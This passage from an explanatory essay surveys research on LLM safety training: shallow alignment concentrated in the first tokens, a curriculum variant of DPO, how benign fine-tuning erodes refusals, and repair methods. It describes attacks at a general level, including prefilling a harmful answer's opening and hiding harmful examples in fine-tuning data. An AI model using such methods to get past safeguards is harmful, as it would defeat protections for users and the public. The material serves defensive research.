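Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model has less harmful knowledge to share. Li, Tang and colleagues tested this in an artificial world of invented drugs. They treated it as safe to say what a drug does, but harmful to say which drug causes a given injury. When they removed only the harmful statements from the training data, attacks still succeeded 31% of the time, or 43% after further fine-tuning, apparently because the model could derive those statements from the permitted ones. Removing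 every mention of injuries brought both rates close to zero, but lowered accuracy on harmless questions from about 73% to 54%. Real subjects are less tidy, but they must often present the same dilemma, since much dangerous knowledge follows from useful knowledge.

### Only a few tokens deep

Even if nobody trains the model again, a safety stage may change it less thoroughly than the test results suggest. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer, a pattern they call shallow safety alignment.

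To measure it, they compared aligned models with their unaligned counterparts one token at a time. The gap at position $t$ is the KL divergence

$$D_t = \sum_v p_t(v)\log\frac{p_t(v)}{q_t(v)}$$

where $p_t(v)$ is the probability that the aligned model gives to token $v$, and $q_t(v)$ is the probability from the unaligned one. If the two models make the same predictions, the gap is zero. Most of the difference was in the opening tokens. The researchers also found that an unaligned model became about as safe as an aligned one if they just made it more likely to begin with a refusal.

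More recent papers also support this view. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues) reports that aligned models barely differ from their base models at later token positions, and *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current safety training as shallow.

The mathematics of preference training makes this shortcut easy to take. An invented model starts its answer to a harmful request with "Sure" 80% of the time and "Sorry" 10% of the time. Training changes these figures to 5% and 90%, and changes nothing else. In the DPO formula, $d$ rises from 0 to

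$$\log\frac{0.90}{0.10} + \log\frac{0.80}{0.05} \approx 5.0$$

With $\beta$ at 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.48. If the opening of an answer determines the rest, harmful answers fall from 80% to about 5%. But once an answer has begun with "Sure", the harmful text that follows is as likely as before, so an attack that gets the model past its first few words will still work.

A ten-minute stage could therefore greatly reduce harmful answers and leave most of the model's behaviour unchanged. Zephyr's stage probably had only about 47 updates, which makes a shallow change more plausible. The published results can't show whether the change is shallow, because they count harmful answers and don't measure which parts of an answer the training affected. A developer could find out by repeating Qi, Panda and colleagues' measurement on the model before and after the stage. A shallow change still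 has some value, since most users will never try to get past a refusal.

Several teams have tried to deepen safety training so that it affects more than the first few tokens of an answer. Qi and colleagues report that this makes a model more robust against some common attacks. Zhao and colleagues train the model to switch to a refusal even after part of a harmful answer. They argue that DPO stops raising the probability of the safe answer once it is slightly ahead, so they use a loss that keeps raising it. *ShallowDefend* has the model assess the request before it commits to an answer, which spreads the effect of training across the assessment. Prateek Mittal, one of Qi's co-authors, says in Princeton University's *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots* that deeper alignment is necessary but won't be enough alone.

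### Staged-Competence: from easy pairs to hard ones

Kumar and colleagues claim to achieve a deeper change by putting the training data in order of difficulty. Their method, Staged-Competence, starts by giving each prompt to the model and comparing its answer with the safe and unsafe answers in the preference pair:

$$m = \cos(e_{\text{model}}, e_{\text{safe}}) - \cos(e_{\text{model}}, e_{\text{unsafe}})$$

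Each $e$ is a list of numbers that represents an answer's meaning, and the cosine measures how similar two answers are. If the model's answer has a similarity of 0.7 to the safe answer and 0.4 to the unsafe one, $m$ is 0.3 and the pair is easy. If the similarities are 0.3 and 0.8, $m$ is −0.5 and the pair is hard.

The researchers sort the pairs from easy to hard, divide them into three equal groups, and train on each group in turn with DPO. Within a group, training starts with the easiest pairs and gradually adds harder ones. After a fraction $s$ of the steps, roughly the easiest fraction $\sqrt{s}$ of the group is in use, so a quarter of the way through, training uses half the pairs. The model trained on one group becomes the reference model for the next.

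The table compares this method with ordinary DPO on the same data. The harmful rates are averages over three sets of direct requests that differ from the training prompts, and the attack figures are averages over five attacks. All are percentages.

| Model | Harmful, before training | Harmful, DPO | Harmful, Staged-Competence | Attacks, DPO | Attacks, Staged-Competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
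| Llama 3 8B | 92.2 | 22.2 | 13.9 | 33.6 | 22.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 88.7 | 38.1 | 13.3 | 48.0 | 31.2 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 73.9 | 10.3 | 2.6 | 30.8 | 8.8 |

On average, Staged-Competence had a harmful-answer rate 13.6 points lower than DPO and reduced attack success by 16.5 points. More than half of the improvement in harmful answers came from Qwen, while the other two models improved by about 8 points each. The starting rates are so high because the models were abliterated. Ordinary DPO accounted for most of the fall from those rates, and the ordering accounted for the rest.

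The evidence on depth is encouraging. Kumar and colleagues measured how much training had lowered the probability of each token in 200 unsafe answers. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, the average drop in log-probability was 3.3 with DPO and 9.0 with Staged-Competence. Even a drop of 3.3 makes a typical token about 27 times less likely, so ordinary DPO was not as shallow here as Qi, Panda and colleagues' work might suggest. However, the unsafe answers resembled those in the training data, and DPO rewards lowering the probability of such answers.

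A better test is an attack that supplies the opening of a harmful answer and leaves the model to continue it, because a refusal that depends on the first few words of the answer gives no protection there. Staged-Competence roughly halved the attack's average success rate, from 45% with DPO to 23%, but the model remained vulnerable.

The models lost little of their other abilities. Staged-Competence lowered MMLU scores by 0.9 to 3.0 points relative to DPO, and the models refused almost none of XSTest's harmless prompts. Label quality seems to matter a lot, though. Llama trained on a noisier dataset about four times as large had a harmful rate of 65.6% even with Staged-Competence.

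It is less clear how much the method would help a model that already has safety training. On the original versions of the three models, ordinary DPO left harmful rates between 0% and 6.7%, and the method's largest further improvement was from 6.7% to 3.8%. Kumar and colleagues report results only on direct requests for these versions, and jailbreaks would have left more room for improvement.

The results also provide little evidence about what ten minutes of training can achieve. The Llama and Qwen models each made five passes over about 7,400 pairs, for roughly 1,150 updates, which is about 25 times as many as Zephyr's final safety stage probably had. The Yi model made four passes over its pairs, for roughly 920 updates.

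### What happens when someone fine-tunes the model again?

People often fine-tune a chat model for a particular job, and this can undo its safety training even if they mean no harm. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, fine-tuned three aligned models on harmless tasks and then tried to repair them with a single example of a refusal. The table gives attack success rates on harmful requests, in percent. The last column gives the range after the repair.

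| Model | Before | After database queries | After school mathematics | After dialogue summaries | After one refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 | 18.5 | 7.6 | 30.9 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6 | 34.5 | 29.4 | 45.2 | 16.4–18.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12.1 | 27.0 | 14.5 | 33.9 | 9.1–10.3 |

Every task made every model less safe, and summarising dialogues had the largest effect. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 also rose, from 0% to 12.4%, after training on database queries. When the researchers mixed 100 harmful examples into the data for the three models in the table, the rates rose above 93%.

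The repair worked in all these cases. The researchers chose one harmful request paired with a polite refusal from 256 candidates, then trained each damaged model on that pair ten times. The training took about a minute for Llama 2 and barely affected its performance on the new task. GPT-4.1 needed ten examples only because OpenAI's fine-tuning service requires at least that many.

Zhang, He and colleagues explain this by comparing the directions in which safety examples push the model's parameters. The push from one general refusal had an overlap of 0.75 to 0.94 with the average push from all 256 examples, where 1 is complete overlap. Fine-tuning may therefore suppress the model's tendency to refuse without destroying it, and almost any good example can restore it. The choice of example still matters, because in one test on Llama 2, attack success after the repair ranged from 0% to 16.4%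 depending on which refusal the researchers used.

A model that sees the same refusal ten times might learn to refuse more of everything, and the main experiments don't measure refusals of harmless requests. Mistral and Qwen both ended up with lower attack success rates than they had before any fine-tuning, as one would expect if they had become more likely to refuse in general. It would be worth running XSTest on the repaired models before relying on the method.

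### Repairs can depend on the prompt format

Guo, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety*, studied an attack in which someone hides harmful examples in a dataset that teaches a useful skill. After they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on database queries and 1,500 harmful examples, the model gave harmful answers to 62.1% of harmful requests, up from 1.7%.

Their repair uses two frozen copies of the model as teachers. The damaged model learns to match the token probabilities of the original, safe version on harmful prompts, and those of the fine-tuned version on database queries so that it keeps its new skill. With 1,500 examples and about 15 minutes of training, the rate of harmful answers fell to 2.4%, and the model did slightly better on database queries than before the repair. The rate was 9.3% with about twice as many examples and 1.8% with four times as many, so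 differences of a few points probably mean little.

The repair looked weaker when the researchers changed the prompt format, the standard text that surrounds a user's message. With a minimal format, the repaired model gave harmful answers to 19.7% of requests, compared with 18.6% for the original Llama 2, which nobody had attacked. Four other repair methods did worse, at 22.3% to 42.3%. Guo and colleagues conclude that all these repairs depend on the prompt, but their own method returned the model almost exactly to its original state, which already had this weakness.

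Developers should therefore test a model in more than one prompt format and retest it after every round of fine-tuning. They should also keep a copy of the safe model, since Guo and colleagues' repair method requires that model as a teacher.

A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can also try to prevent the damage. Qi and colleagues limit how much later training can change the opening tokens of an answer. When Zhang, He and colleagues tested this on Llama 2, training on database queries raised attack success to 3.3% with the limit and 15.4% without it, and the model's score on the queries was only about a point lower with the limit. People who download a model and train it on their own computers can leave out both the safeguards and the repair.
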